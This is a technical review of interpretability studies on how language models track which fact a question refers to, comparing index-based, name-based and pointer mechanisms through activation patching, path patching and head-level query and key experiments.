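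Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this combination could explain why language models often fail to use information in the middle of long documents. This is plausible but untested, because the patches measure which signal controls the answer, and the researchers did not show that restoring the weakened name signal would improve recall. Results from prompt pairs built on compact lists carry over to moderately longer texts but not to very long ones.

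### Sorting prompts by how well the index predicts the answer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the U-shape by plotting their results against place in the list, so they first had to suspect that place mattered. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds such patterns from the patches alone.

The researchers used gemma-2-2b-it and lists of ten facts such as "John fills a cup with beer". They took 512 prompts that the model answered correctly and patched the last-token state at layer 15 from every prompt into every other, more than 260,000 patches in all. They counted two prompts as compatible if the index predicted the answer for patches in both directions. They then searched for a large group of prompts in which at least 98 percent of the pairs were compatible.

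Only 24 percent of pairs were compatible, but they were concentrated in one group. The prompts in that group mostly asked about one of the first three facts or the last one, while the remaining prompts mostly asked about facts four to nine. The method had recovered the U-shape without any information about position.

Li and colleagues also tested whether they could predict which new prompts would belong to the group. When they selected prompts only by where the fact in question came in the list, the index correctly predicted 90 percent of the patches. When they instead used features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks the model's activations down into many features, few of which are active at once), the figure rose to 98 percent. Prompts about the same place in the list therefore differ in some other way that affects whether the index works, and an average for each place would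 hide that difference.

If two prompts ask about the same place in the list, the index predicts that the answer will not change, so a patch with no effect counts as a success. This applies to roughly one pair in ten overall and about one in four in a group that covers only four places. Leaving out such pairs avoids the problem. The method also tests only one hypothesis at a time. It shows that the index fails for questions about the middle of the list, but not what the model uses there. Finding that out would require sorting the prompts again by the predictions of the name match and the pointer.

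### A shift from position to content after visual training

The same kind of patch can compare models before and after further training. Buzeta and colleagues noticed that models trained to process images sometimes do better on text-only retrieval than the language models they were built from. On one task, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0 percent and Qwen3-8B scored 62.6 percent. The researchers wanted to know whether image training had changed how the models bind information.

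To study this under controlled conditions, they trained a 12-layer transformer on a task with two lists. The first pairs colors with shapes, such as "red circle, green triangle", and the second pairs the shapes with labels. Given a color, the model has to return the matching label. No training example had more than eight objects. After training on text alone, the model was perfect within that range but averaged 37.2 percent accuracy on longer lists. They then trained it further, first with images of the shapes in place of the first list and then with more text, and its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5 percent.

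Patching showed that the text-only models relied almost exclusively on position at the layer where binding occurred, while the image-trained models relied mainly on content. Buzeta and colleagues then blocked attention between pairs of tokens and trained probes to trace the steps. In the text-only models, the color token in the question receives the position of the matching color in the first list, and each label in the second list receives the position of its shape in the first list. The model outputs the label whose position matches the color's, so no token needs to represent "red circle" as a unit. In the image-trained models, the shape token receives its color, and the model then looks up the label by color or by shape, depending on the training run.

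Their explanation is that a shape can appear anywhere in an image, so the model can't use its location to find the answer and has to match on content. But the comparison between 37.2 and 69.5 percent doesn't isolate the effect of images. Before the image stage, the researchers had trained the model with meaningless tokens between the pairs, which on its own raised accuracy on longer lists to 57.5 percent. They had also trained it to name the shape that goes with a color, and continued this during the image stage, which may have encouraged the model to link colors with shapes.

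Every pair in the first textual list is two tokens long, so "position" could again mean either token position or object index. The failure on longer lists fits both readings, since a model might fail on either an unfamiliar position or an unfamiliar count.

Buzeta and colleagues ran the task and code from Gur-Arieh and colleagues on the Qwen models and found a change in the same direction. The table shows how strongly the models relied on content relative to position.

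| Generation | Language model | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.82 | 2.46 |

The ratio rose in each generation, but the increase was large only in Qwen 3, and the researchers give no margin of error. All three language models were already above 1, so unlike the small text-only transformer, they did not depend mainly on position. The released models may also differ in more than their exposure to images. The small transformer is stronger evidence that training can change the mechanism, and the Qwen results are consistent with this.

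### Tracing the signals back to the list

A patch at the last token changes what the model searches for. To test whether the list contains matching information, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also patched the states at tokens in the list. They began with "The pen is in box A and the ball is in box Q" and replaced the states at "A" and "Q" with those from counterfactuals that each changed one kind of information.

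| Information tested | Counterfactual list | Question | Answer without the patch | Answer if the model uses the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object index | The ball is in box Q and the pen is in box A | Which box is the ball in? | Q | A |
| Object's name | The ball is in box A and the pen is in box Q | Which box is the ball in? | Q | A |
| Pointer | The ball is in box A and the pen is in box Q | What is in box Q? | ball | pen |

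In the first row, for example, "A" is still paired with the pen but is now in the second fact. The question is still about the second fact, so matching by index leads to "A".

All of the signals were present in the list and affected the answer about as strongly as the corresponding signals at the last token. In gemma-2-2b-it, the model used the index and the name from layers 12 to 19 and the pointer from layers 6 to 12. The pointer has to be available earlier because the model must first copy it from the list to the question. Blocking attention in layers 8 to 12 from the key word in the question to its earlier copy in the list and the token after that copy reduced accuracy to 6 percent on questions that depend on the pointer. On questions that the model can answer using the name, blocking attention from the key word to all of the listed items left accuracy at 90 percent.

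The patches at both ends show that the list and the last token carry matching information and that the model uses it. They don't identify which heads compare them, because a patch at the last token changes the queries of all later heads. A feed-forward network might also change the copied information before any head uses it. Blocking attention to the target showed that the lookup passes through attention, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not block individual heads.

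## Finding out what the index counts

An index that selects the "second" fact could be counting sentences, names, foods or facts. These counts are all the same in our prompt, but an experimenter can separate them by changing the text before "Joe loves jam." The table shows Joe's place by each count. A repeated sentence adds to the sentence count, but a repeated name, food or fact counts only once.

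| Text before "Joe loves jam." | Token position of "Joe" | Sentence | Name | Food | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann loves ale. | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| This is known. Ann loves ale. | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ann loves ale. Ann loves ale. | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ann and Max love ale. | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Ann loves ale. Ann hates tea. | 9 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Ann loves ale and tea. | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

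A "fact" here is a single statement, so "Ann and Max love ale" is one fact. Zhou also counts it as one. Any two counts differ in at least one row. Researchers have tried most of these edits in some form.

### Decoding a count of words

An early experiment tested whether the index counts words. It built on a finding from *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of GPT-2 Small. Certain heads in that model passed on whether a name was the first or second name in the sentence, and this information still had its effect when the researchers patched it into sentences with the names at other token positions.

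Nanda, in *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, asked whether the same model also keeps track of words, which can be several tokens long. Each prompt had a fixed opening of about 19 tokens followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. He trained a probe on the residual stream after layer 3 to predict a word's place among the seven from its last token. Because the lengths varied, the same token position could hold the end of the second word in one prompt and the end of the third in another. The probe usually distinguished these cases, so it was not just reading token position, but it did much worse on later words.

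Nanda spent only a few hours on the experiment and lists its weaknesses himself. He did not balance token position across the seven words, so the probe could partly rely on position. It could also use whether a token begins with a space. If a word's last token begins with a space, the word is only one token long, and at any given position, shorter words mean a higher count. He also did not test whether the model uses the count.

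He also guessed how a model might count. A head could give a score of 3 to the last full stop, a score of 1 to every token that starts a word, and ignore everything else. The share of its attention on word starts would then be 0.12 after one word, 0.21 after two, 0.45 after six and 0.49 after seven. The share rises by 0.09 from the first word to the second, but by only 0.04 from the sixth to the seventh. Such a head would distinguish early items more clearly than late ones, whatever items it counted.

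### Moving along the order direction

In 2024, Dai and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations that encodes order, and showed that changing the activations along it changes the answer. They used lists of seven facts, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", followed by a query such as "Box Z contains the". They collected the activations at the box's letter in the query and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In layer 8 of Llama2-7B, the activations were arranged along one direction by the boxes' place in the list.

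Dai and colleagues then moved the activation for the first box along this direction in equal steps. In one example, the answer changed from "coffee" to "stone" after one step and to "map", the third object, after two. It was still "map" after three steps, then became "string" after four, skipping "coat", the fourth object. They explain that each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step can stay within one range or jump over the next.

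They tested for token position by putting filler of various lengths before the list. The value along the direction correlated strongly with a box's place in the list and hardly at all with the length of the filler. This rules out absolute position but not relative distance, because filler before the list doesn't change the distance between the list and the query.

Another control resembles the third row of our table. In one context, a fixed statement appears twice before the statement about the target box. In the other, it appears once, followed by a statement about a different box. The target is at the same token position and in the third statement both times, but it is the second distinct box in the first context and the third in the other. The activations still spread out by the order of distinct boxes, which is evidence against the index being either token position or the number of statements.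 This evidence comes from comparing two plots by eye, so it is weaker than the result of moving the activation.

The direction was still present when Dai and colleagues replaced the facts with sentences that state no relation and only mention an object and a box, for example as "scattered around". The values for objects and their corresponding boxes remained strongly correlated, though slightly less than before. This suggests that the index counts mentioned items rather than facts. Their later paper, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), reports a related subspace that keeps its structure when they shuffle or remove parts of the text, and that they can still use to steer the answer.

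### Pointers, addresses and payloads

Dai and colleagues edited only the query, so their results don't explain how the query connects to the list. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues proposed a mechanism for this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). They used stories such as one in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and asked what one of the characters believes a container holds.

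In a lookback, the model copies the same piece of information to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token is the address, and the copy at the later token is the pointer. The earlier token also holds the payload, the information the model will need. A head computes its query from the pointer and its key from the address. If the query and key match, the head's value carries the payload to the later token. The two copies don't have to be identical, as long as the query and key matrices turn them into vectors with a high dot product.

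Prakash and colleagues propose that the model gives each character, object and state (here, the drink) an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its type. When the question is about Carla and the cup, the model answers in two lookbacks:

1. The IDs of Carla and the cup are the pointers at the last token. Copies of them at "coffee" are the addresses, and the payload is the ordering ID of the drink, "second".
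2. This ID becomes the next pointer. It leads to the drink with the same ID, and the payload is the word "coffee".

To test the second lookback, they used a counterfactual with the characters and objects in reverse order and with new drinks. Its correct answer was "tea", the first drink. They patched the last token's state from the counterfactual into the original run of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. From layer 56 onward, the patch changed the answer to "tea", as it would if the state already contained the word. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the original story, which is not the correct answer to either prompt. At those layers, the state must therefore have carried the drink's place rather than the drink itself.

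Patching can also miss an effect if it changes the address and pointer together, because they still match and the answer stays the same. To prevent this, Prakash and colleagues had to freeze the states at the drink tokens when they patched the character and object tokens.

These experiments are weaker evidence that the model keeps three separate counts. They swapped the characters and the objects together, and each sentence about an action contains one character, one object and one drink, so an index for the sentence would predict the same changes in the answer. Swapping only the objects would be a better test, because Carla would still be the second character but would act on the first object. Every story also has only two characters and follows a fixed template, so the IDs could partly reflect token position.

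### Separating facts from names

Zhou compared a count of facts with a count of names directly. In the earlier formula $h = c + a_p$, he calls $a_p$ the address of the fact in place $p$, and his hypothesis is that it is the same in every context. To remove the context part $c$, Zhou averaged the states for all the questions about one list and subtracted this average from each:

$$h - \bar h = a_p - \bar a$$

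where $\bar h$ is the average state and $\bar a$ is the average of the list's addresses. If the hypothesis is right, what remains depends only on the fact's place. He estimated it for each of four places and tested the estimates on new names and foods. They explained 66 percent of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B, 29 percent in Gemma-3-4B and 49 percent in Llama-3.1-8B.

Similar averages for each person explained none of the variance. This comparison is unfair to matching by name, because the names differed between sets of contexts, so each average combined many different names. Zhou therefore repeated the analysis within sets that used the same names throughout. In the first block, the name explained 93 to 99 percent of the variance. At the later blocks where he made his edits, the name and the fact's place together explained at most 10 percentage points more than the place alone.

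The reversal test described earlier also counts against a state organized by name, and Zhou found the same reversal in eleven other models. The weakest result was a cosine of −0.44, in the base version of Gemma-3-4B. But the reversal changes the order of both the names and the facts at the same time.

To test whether the index counts names or facts, Zhou used lists that begin "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Dave then eats the plum and Emma the fig. Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. Zhou estimated the addresses from ordinary lists with one person per fact, then compared them with the states for questions about people whose place among the names differed from their place among the facts. The state was nearer to the address for the fact's place than to the one for the name's place in 99.2 percent of cases in Qwen and 96.2 percent in both Gemma and Llama.

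He then tried to change the answer by adding a difference between two vectors to the state. If the index counts facts, adding $a_4 - a_2$ for a question about Carol should give "fig", the food in the fourth fact. If it counts names, adding $a_4 - a_3$ should give "plum", the food of Dave, the fourth person. The vectors chosen by fact order gave the predicted food in 65.3, 34.0 and 12.1 percent of cases in the three models, while those chosen by name order never did. The rate for Llama is low, but its vectors gave the predicted food only 21.9 percent of the time even when the two orders agreed.

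Each fact in these lists still has its own sentence and its own food, so the test can distinguish an index that counts facts from one that counts names, but not from one that counts sentences or foods.

### Tokens, sentences and roles

Zhou's averaged vectors could select a fact in a new list of four, but this depended on the model having read the facts. Vectors computed from the question alone never selected the intended fact, and vectors computed from a plain list of the names selected it in at most 3.9 percent of cases.

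To test whether the vectors encode token distance, he lengthened some facts and added filler between facts or before the question. He then looked at the edits for which order and distance predicted different facts. Order predicted the answer more often than distance from the question did, by 72.1 percentage points in Qwen, 58.9 in Gemma and 28.4 in Llama. He also tested whether a vector shifts the search by a fixed number of tokens from the original fact. Order again predicted the answer more often, by 60.7, 65.2 and 17.6 points.

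A test on short paragraphs helps to show whether the index counts facts or sentences. These paragraphs stated four facts in varied wording, with two or three unrelated sentences between them about things like the weather. A vector that moved the selection forward by one sentence would often land on an unrelated sentence. The vectors from ordinary lists still selected the intended fact in 44.5, 42.4 and 14.0 percent of cases, compared with 80.5, 52.2 and 29.3 percent on lists with the same names and foods. Vectors estimated from paragraphs did no better on other paragraphs, so the lower rates don't mean that paragraphs need a different index.

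Another experiment, in the fifth row of our table, used lists with two facts about each person, such as "Alice eats the apple. Alice carries the pear." Switching from what Alice eats to what she carries changes the fact but not the person, so an index that counted people could not produce this switch. Zhou put the facts in a new order and chose each vector by the facts' new places. For switches between two facts about the same person, the vectors produced the intended answer in 61.6 percent of cases in Qwen and 19.9 percent in Gemma. The test is uninformative for Llama, because the ceiling was only 11.8 percent.

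The state contains information about the role a question asks for as well as a place in the list. For a fact such as "Alice loves Bob", the questions "Whom does Alice love?" and "Who loves Bob?" are about the same fact but ask for different roles. Averages for each combination of place and role explained 82, 65 and 70 percent of the variance in new contexts. A sum of one part for the place and one part for the role explained almost as much, at 77, 58 and 63 percent.

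The last row of our table is still open. Zhou's definition gives each fact one content, so his results can't rule out that the index counts foods. A list that begins "Ann loves ale and tea" would test this, since "jam" would be the third food but belong to the second fact.

### Why later places are harder to reach

Nanda's probe did worse on later words, and Zhou found something similar for facts. Zhou repeated the transfer test with lists of four, six and eight facts, using a different pool of names and foods. The last column compares the distance between the seventh and eighth addresses with the distance between the first and second.

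| Model | Four facts | Six facts | Eight facts | Last gap relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6% | 50.4% | 33.7% | 0.44 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 48.4% | 30.2% | 21.1% | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.1% | 11.0% | 7.2% | 0.25 |

The addresses form a chain in which later neighbors are closer together. Zhou uses a simple model to show why this matters. Suppose the edited state is the intended address plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and the later layers select the fact with the nearest address. If there are $n$ facts and the nearest other address is at distance $d$, the probability of selecting the intended fact is between

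$$1 - (n-1)\,\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - \bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\bar\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. With eight facts and $d = 6\sigma$, the edit works at least 99 percent of the time. If the distance is half as large, the probability is somewhere between 53 and 93 percent. In Zhou's data, the distance to the nearest neighbor explained 82 percent of the variation in success within models.

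The spacing between addresses depends on how many facts came before, not on how many follow. When Zhou removed later facts from a list, the earlier addresses hardly moved. In Gemma, the gap between the fourth and fifth addresses was 18 to 20 percent of the first gap at every list length. A head that counts the way Nanda suggested would also place later items closer together, though nobody has shown that these models contain one. With his scores, the step from the seventh item to the eighth is about 36 percent of the first step.

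### Order of mention and mixed mechanisms

Zhou concludes that models represent the fact a question asks about by its order, not by the name in the question. This seems to conflict with the results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who found a mix of mechanisms in which the index determined only about 20 percent of answers in the middle of a list. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so a difference between models can't be the main explanation.

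List length explains part of the disagreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of 20 facts in their main experiments and found that models relied more on the index in shorter lists. Zhou mostly used four facts, and his vectors became less reliable as the lists grew to eight. He accepts that models also use names and pointers in long lists, and suggests that the index becomes imprecise there because the addresses are crowded.

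The choice of layer is a less convincing explanation, because both studies intervened about 70 percent of the way through the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched layer 18 of 26 in gemma-2-2b-it, and Zhou edited block 20 of 28 in Qwen. But Zhou chose blocks where such edits worked well, which favors the index, and the choice can matter a lot. On one set of prompts, the averaged vector selected the intended fact in 44.3 percent of cases at Gemma's block 22 and in none at block 23, although the model's own state for the intended question still worked at block 23.

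The most important difference between the experiments is whether a name match or pointer can lead to an answer as well as the index. In the prompt pairs of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, both lists contain the same names and foods, so all three can. Zhou's vectors are averages over other names and foods, which removes most of the information a name match or pointer would need. When he replaced the whole state, the new state came from a list whose names and foods did not appear in the original, so neither a name match nor a pointer could lead to an answer. His success rates of 80.9, 72.0 and 51.3 percent for this edit therefore measure how well the index works when the other two can't.

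On the same prompts, adding an averaged vector worked in only 55.5, 44.3 and 25.8 percent of cases. This edit leaves the original name in the state, where it may still favor the original answer. Averaging may also lose part of the address, so the gap alone doesn't show that the name has an effect.

The two sets of results are compatible if the index can select a fact on its own in a short list but shares control with other signals when they are available. Zhou's phrase "not by name" is stronger than his evidence supports, especially for Gemma. Within sets of fixed names, the fact's place explained 22 percent of the variance at Gemma's main block, while the food that the question asks for explained 43 percent. The information about the food could be an early form of the answer or the pointer that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe. Testing Gur-Arieh and colleagues' prompt pairs on lists of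 four, eight and 20 facts, at every layer where Zhou's vectors work, could settle much of this.

### An index that marks a setting

An index doesn't have to count anything. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." Both colors belong to the same cup, so the word "cup" isn't enough to retrieve the right one. The model must also distinguish reality from the painting, which the researchers call discourse spaces. Beliefs, dreams and the past are other examples.

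Distributed alignment search trains a small subspace so that swapping its contents between two runs produces the predicted answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping a learned four-dimensional subspace at the word "cup" made the model give the painting's color every time. A random direction and the average difference between the two spaces each did so in 58 percent of cases. A vector found by averaging can therefore fail even when the model has a usable index.

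Success is less surprising when a subspace has been trained to change the answer, so transfer to new cases is better evidence. Steele and colleagues trained a subspace on one kind of space, such as hypothetical situations, and applied it unchanged to others, such as beliefs and the past. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the effect on the kind used in training, transfer averaged 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B.

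The two statements appeared in random order, so a subspace that encoded only "first" or "second" could not have reliably selected the painting. If the statement about reality had always come first, a label for the painting and an index for the second statement would have predicted the same answers.

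## Patching the queries and keys of a single head

Patching the last token's residual stream changes the queries of every later head, so it can't show which head uses the index, the name or the pointer. To find out what one head compares, an experimenter has to change the vectors inside that head.

### Finding a head worth testing

Most heads have little effect on any given answer. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to find those that do. They studied how GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads, completes prompts in which one of two names appears twice. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3 percent of the time.

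If an experimenter patches a head's output in the ordinary way, the result includes everything that later heads do with the change. Path patching measures only the direct effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen input of another, the receiver. If that input is the receiver's query, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt that lacks the relevant information, and save every head's output. Wang and colleagues used second prompts with three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice.
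2. Run the original prompt again, with the sender's output from the second prompt and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. Let the feed-forward networks recompute.
3. Save the query that the receiver computes in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, overwrite only the receiver's query with the saved one, and measure the change in the answer.

Freezing the other heads prevents the change from reaching the receiver through a third head. Wang and colleagues averaged the effect over more than 200 prompt pairs.

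Wang and colleagues started with the model's output as the receiver and worked backward. They found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that attend to "Mary" from the last token and copy the name, and called them name mover heads. They then made the queries of these heads the next receiver. They tested the queries rather than the keys because "Mary" comes before the second "John", so its key can't contain information about which name appears twice. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a large effect on the queries. Without their signal, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues named these four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence.

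In a model without a causal mask, the keys can contain the deciding information. Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, swapped queries, keys and values separately in ALBERT, which reads text in both directions. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" refers to Paul, but replacing "successful" with "available" makes it refer to George. One head in the last layer attends from the pronoun to one of the two names. Swapping the names' keys in this head between the two sentences clearly affected which name the model chose.

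A head may matter even if patching it has only a small effect. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the model's lead for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. Yamakoshi and colleagues warn that patching one place at a time can miss these backup heads, and can also count an effect that several heads produce together once for each head.

### Query, keys and attention pattern

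The prompt pairs from Gur-Arieh and colleagues can also be used to test a single head. If an experimenter copies only that head's query from the counterfactual prompt, the index, name and pointer hypotheses each predict that the head will attend to a different food, just as they predicted different answers.

Patching only the keys changes what the query can match. The earlier test, which froze the query and edited the list, changes the attention pattern in the same way, but it also changes the values, so its effect on the answer can differ.

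Patching the pattern alone means overwriting the attention weights and keeping the original values. This shows whether it matters where the head attends, but not why it attends there. The two prompts must also have corresponding tokens, because each weight belongs to a particular token.

The experimenter should measure attention and the answer separately. Attention can move without changing the answer if the value at the new token contains nothing useful, or if other heads compensate. A query patch can change the answer only by changing the head's attention weights, so if the answer changes and the weights don't, there is a mistake in the code. Another check is to copy the query and all the keys together, which must reproduce the counterfactual attention pattern.

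To test whether a head's query and keys match each other, the experimenter can change the query, the keys, or both. Suppose the question is about Joe, and the query contains "second". The experimenter changes "second" to "third" in the query, swaps "second" and "third" in the keys at "jam" and "pie", or does both. The table shows how much higher the head scores "pie" than "jam", assuming each match or preference adds 3 to a score.

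| Head | No change | Query changed | Keys exchanged | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the query's index with the key's | −3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Always prefers a key with "second" | −3 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always prefers the token ten places back | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Adds the first two | −6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

A head responds to a change in the query only if it matches the query against the keys. If swapping the keys moves the head's attention but changing the query doesn't, the keys contain the object index but the query doesn't select by it.

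The last column follows from the others. Write $D$ for the key at "pie" minus the key at "jam". Ignoring the division by $\sqrt d$, the lead of "pie" is $q \cdot D$. Changing the query to $q'$ changes the lead by $(q' - q)\cdot D$, and exchanging the keys changes it by $-2q \cdot D$. Doing both changes it by

$$-(q + q')\cdot D = -2q\cdot D - (q' - q)\cdot D$$

which is the effect of the keys minus the effect of the query. The combined edit is therefore a check on the procedure rather than a third piece of evidence.

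### Before or after the rotation

In a RoPE model, the experimenter should copy keys, like queries, before the head rotates them. A key copied after rotation keeps the rotation for its old position, so the head scores it as if it were still there.

Patching before rotation tests what the vectors contain. If the experimenter swaps the keys after rotation, the third row of the table becomes −3, −3, 3 and 3, the same as the second row. A head that attends ten tokens back would then seem to prefer an object index. Patching both before and after rotation exposes this mistake.

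Averaging rotated vectors also causes a problem, because keys in the fastest-rotating pairs of dimensions largely cancel out when averaged over prompts of different lengths.

Neither problem arises in GPT-2 Small, which has learned position vectors instead of RoPE.

### Position and name signals in GPT-2 Small

The S-inhibition heads might tell the name movers to avoid the word "John" or to avoid the place where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal. To separate them, they edited the sentences from which they copied the S-inhibition heads' outputs:

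- Random names in the same places keep the position signal but make the token signal irrelevant.
- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps the token signal and reverses the position signal.
- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" reverses both.

They combined these edits to create six sets of sentences. They then copied the four heads' outputs from each set into the original run and measured the correct name's logit minus the other name's. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

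| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With the original position signal and a random name, the model still chose the correct name. With the original name and a reversed position signal, it chose the wrong one. Wang and colleagues summarize the results as

$$\text{lead} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

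where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name. The position signal therefore had more than twice the effect of the token signal. The formula's average error is 7 percent of the original lead, but all six results are higher than it predicts. Adding a constant of 0.28 reduces the error to about 3 percent. The constant may come from heads that the patch left alone, which still had the original information.

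The two signals add up almost exactly, as they would in a head that sums two matches. But the leads are averages over many sentences, and several name movers contribute to them, so this doesn't show what any single name mover does.

The position signal doesn't encode absolute position. When Wang and colleagues copied it from sentences with longer beginnings, the lead barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. They expect the signal to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John". But a longer beginning changes neither that distance nor the order of the names, so a signal that encodes "second name" would explain the result equally well. Copying the signal from sentences with filler between the first two names and the repeated one would distinguish the two explanations.

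The signal comes from earlier heads that attend from the second "John" to the first, or to the token after it. Replacing these heads' outputs with ones carrying a different position signal reduced the lead at least 88 percent as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing only the repeated name had less than 8 percent of that effect, so the token signal must mostly come from elsewhere.

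The S-inhibition heads also have to find the second "John". Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, split GPT-2 Small's weight matrices into many simple components. Removing one component from the query matrix and one from the key matrix of an S-inhibition head greatly reduced its attention to the repeated name. The key component gets its input partly from the earlier heads that detect repetition. Because this edit changes the head's own weights, it is more direct evidence than a residual stream patch that the head compares the vectors from these two components.

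### "Nth item" or letter in Chinchilla

In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues could reverse one signal while keeping the other. This is harder with multiple-choice questions, where the second option is nearly always labelled B. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied such questions in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. It found a group of heads, which it called Correct Letter heads, that attend from the last token to the letter of the correct option and make the model output that letter.

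Each letter comes before the text of its option, so the key at "B" can't encode whether the second option is correct. The query has to specify the correct option, using information from other heads that attend to that option's text.

Lieberum and colleagues split each query and key into its average over many prompts and its deviation from that average:

$$q \cdot k = \bar q \cdot \bar k + q_\delta \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot k_\delta + q_\delta \cdot k_\delta$$

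The first two terms are the same for all four letters. Of the other two, only the last contained much information about which letter was correct. The heads therefore match something that varies in both the query and the key. They don't rely on a fixed query that prefers a key marked as correct, which is the mechanism in the second row of the table of leads.

To find out what the head matches on, Lieberum and colleagues copied the query and the keys at the letters from one prompt into another, allowing the copied vectors to change only the attention pattern. The patch worked equally well when they reduced the vectors to three dimensions. The prompts differed in length, so the letters were at different token positions, which is evidence against a match on absolute position.

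Removing the introduction or changing the punctuation between options made no significant difference, but changing the labels did. With random letters such as O, E, B and P, the patch recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The change of letters should not have mattered if the vectors encoded only "first item" or "second item", and the patch should have failed completely if they encoded only A, B, C or D. The test with the labels 1 to 4 is hard to interpret because the model did badly on it even without a patch, and the heads paid almost no attention to the numbers.

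With new labels, the deviations pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter, which helps to explain the partial success. If both vectors become 30 percent shorter, their dot product falls by about half. A correct label whose attention score was 4 higher than those of three others would then lead by only about 2, and its weight among the four would fall from 0.95 to 0.70, so the heads would still favor the right place in the list, but less reliably.

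Lieberum and colleagues conclude that "item number" describes the vectors only to a first approximation. Unfamiliar labels could also explain the drop, since few lists in the training data use O, E, B and P. An experimenter could avoid this problem by shuffling the familiar letters, for example by patching a query from an ordinary prompt whose answer is B into a prompt with options labeled C, A, D and B. The head should attend to "A", the second label, if it matches by index, and to "B" if it matches by letter.

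### Choosing an option before choosing its letter

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, reassigned the option letters to find out when a model represents the correct option's place and when it represents its letter. They trained probes in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on ordinary science questions and tested them on questions with reassigned letters. At the line break after the last option, probes in the middle layers could identify the correct option's place but not its letter. Close to where the model answers, probes in late layers could identify the letter but no longer the place.

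Wong and colleagues propose that the model first selects an option by its place in the list and later finds the matching letter. A Correct Letter head could find the letter if its query contained the selected option's place, such as "second", its keys contained the labels' places and its values contained the letters. But Wong and colleagues studied only the residual stream, and what the head matches on may differ between models. Reassigning the letters changed the label representations much more in Qwen than in Llama, where order in the list seemed to matter more.

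Probes can decode the chosen place early, but the evidence that the model uses it in that form is weak. Wong and colleagues patched the part of the residual stream that the probes use. Patching it at the line break hardly affected the answer, but patching it at the opening bracket just before the answer had a strong effect.

They also patched a single direction that marks an option as correct, at the line break after each option. In Llama, when they reassigned the letters, the patch recovered 87 percent of the drop in the original letter's logit if they matched options by letter, but had no effect if they matched them by text. They take this as a sign that the direction is linked to the letter. However, the same text is correct in both prompts, so matching by text replaces one "correct" mark with another, which should have no effect whether or not the direction is linked to the letter.

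### A circuit for boxes that swap contents

Oh and Demberg (2026) combined path patching, pattern patching and separate edits to queries and keys in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. In their prompts, a rabbit is in Box R, a sock is in Box S and a toy is in Box T. The model is told to swap the contents of R and S, and is then asked what is in Box R.

The model could either update its record of every box as soon as it reads about the swap, or keep the original record and look in a different place when it answers. Patching the state right after the swap had only a limited effect, while patching the final colon had a strong effect for every box. Oh and Demberg therefore favor the second explanation.

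They used path patching to trace the computation back from the answer, through the values of some heads and the queries of others. Removing heads that contributed less than 1 percent left a circuit of 38 of Gemma-2-9B's 672 heads. When they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, the model's accuracy was 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model. Random sets of 38 heads scored 0.34, about the same as guessing among three objects.

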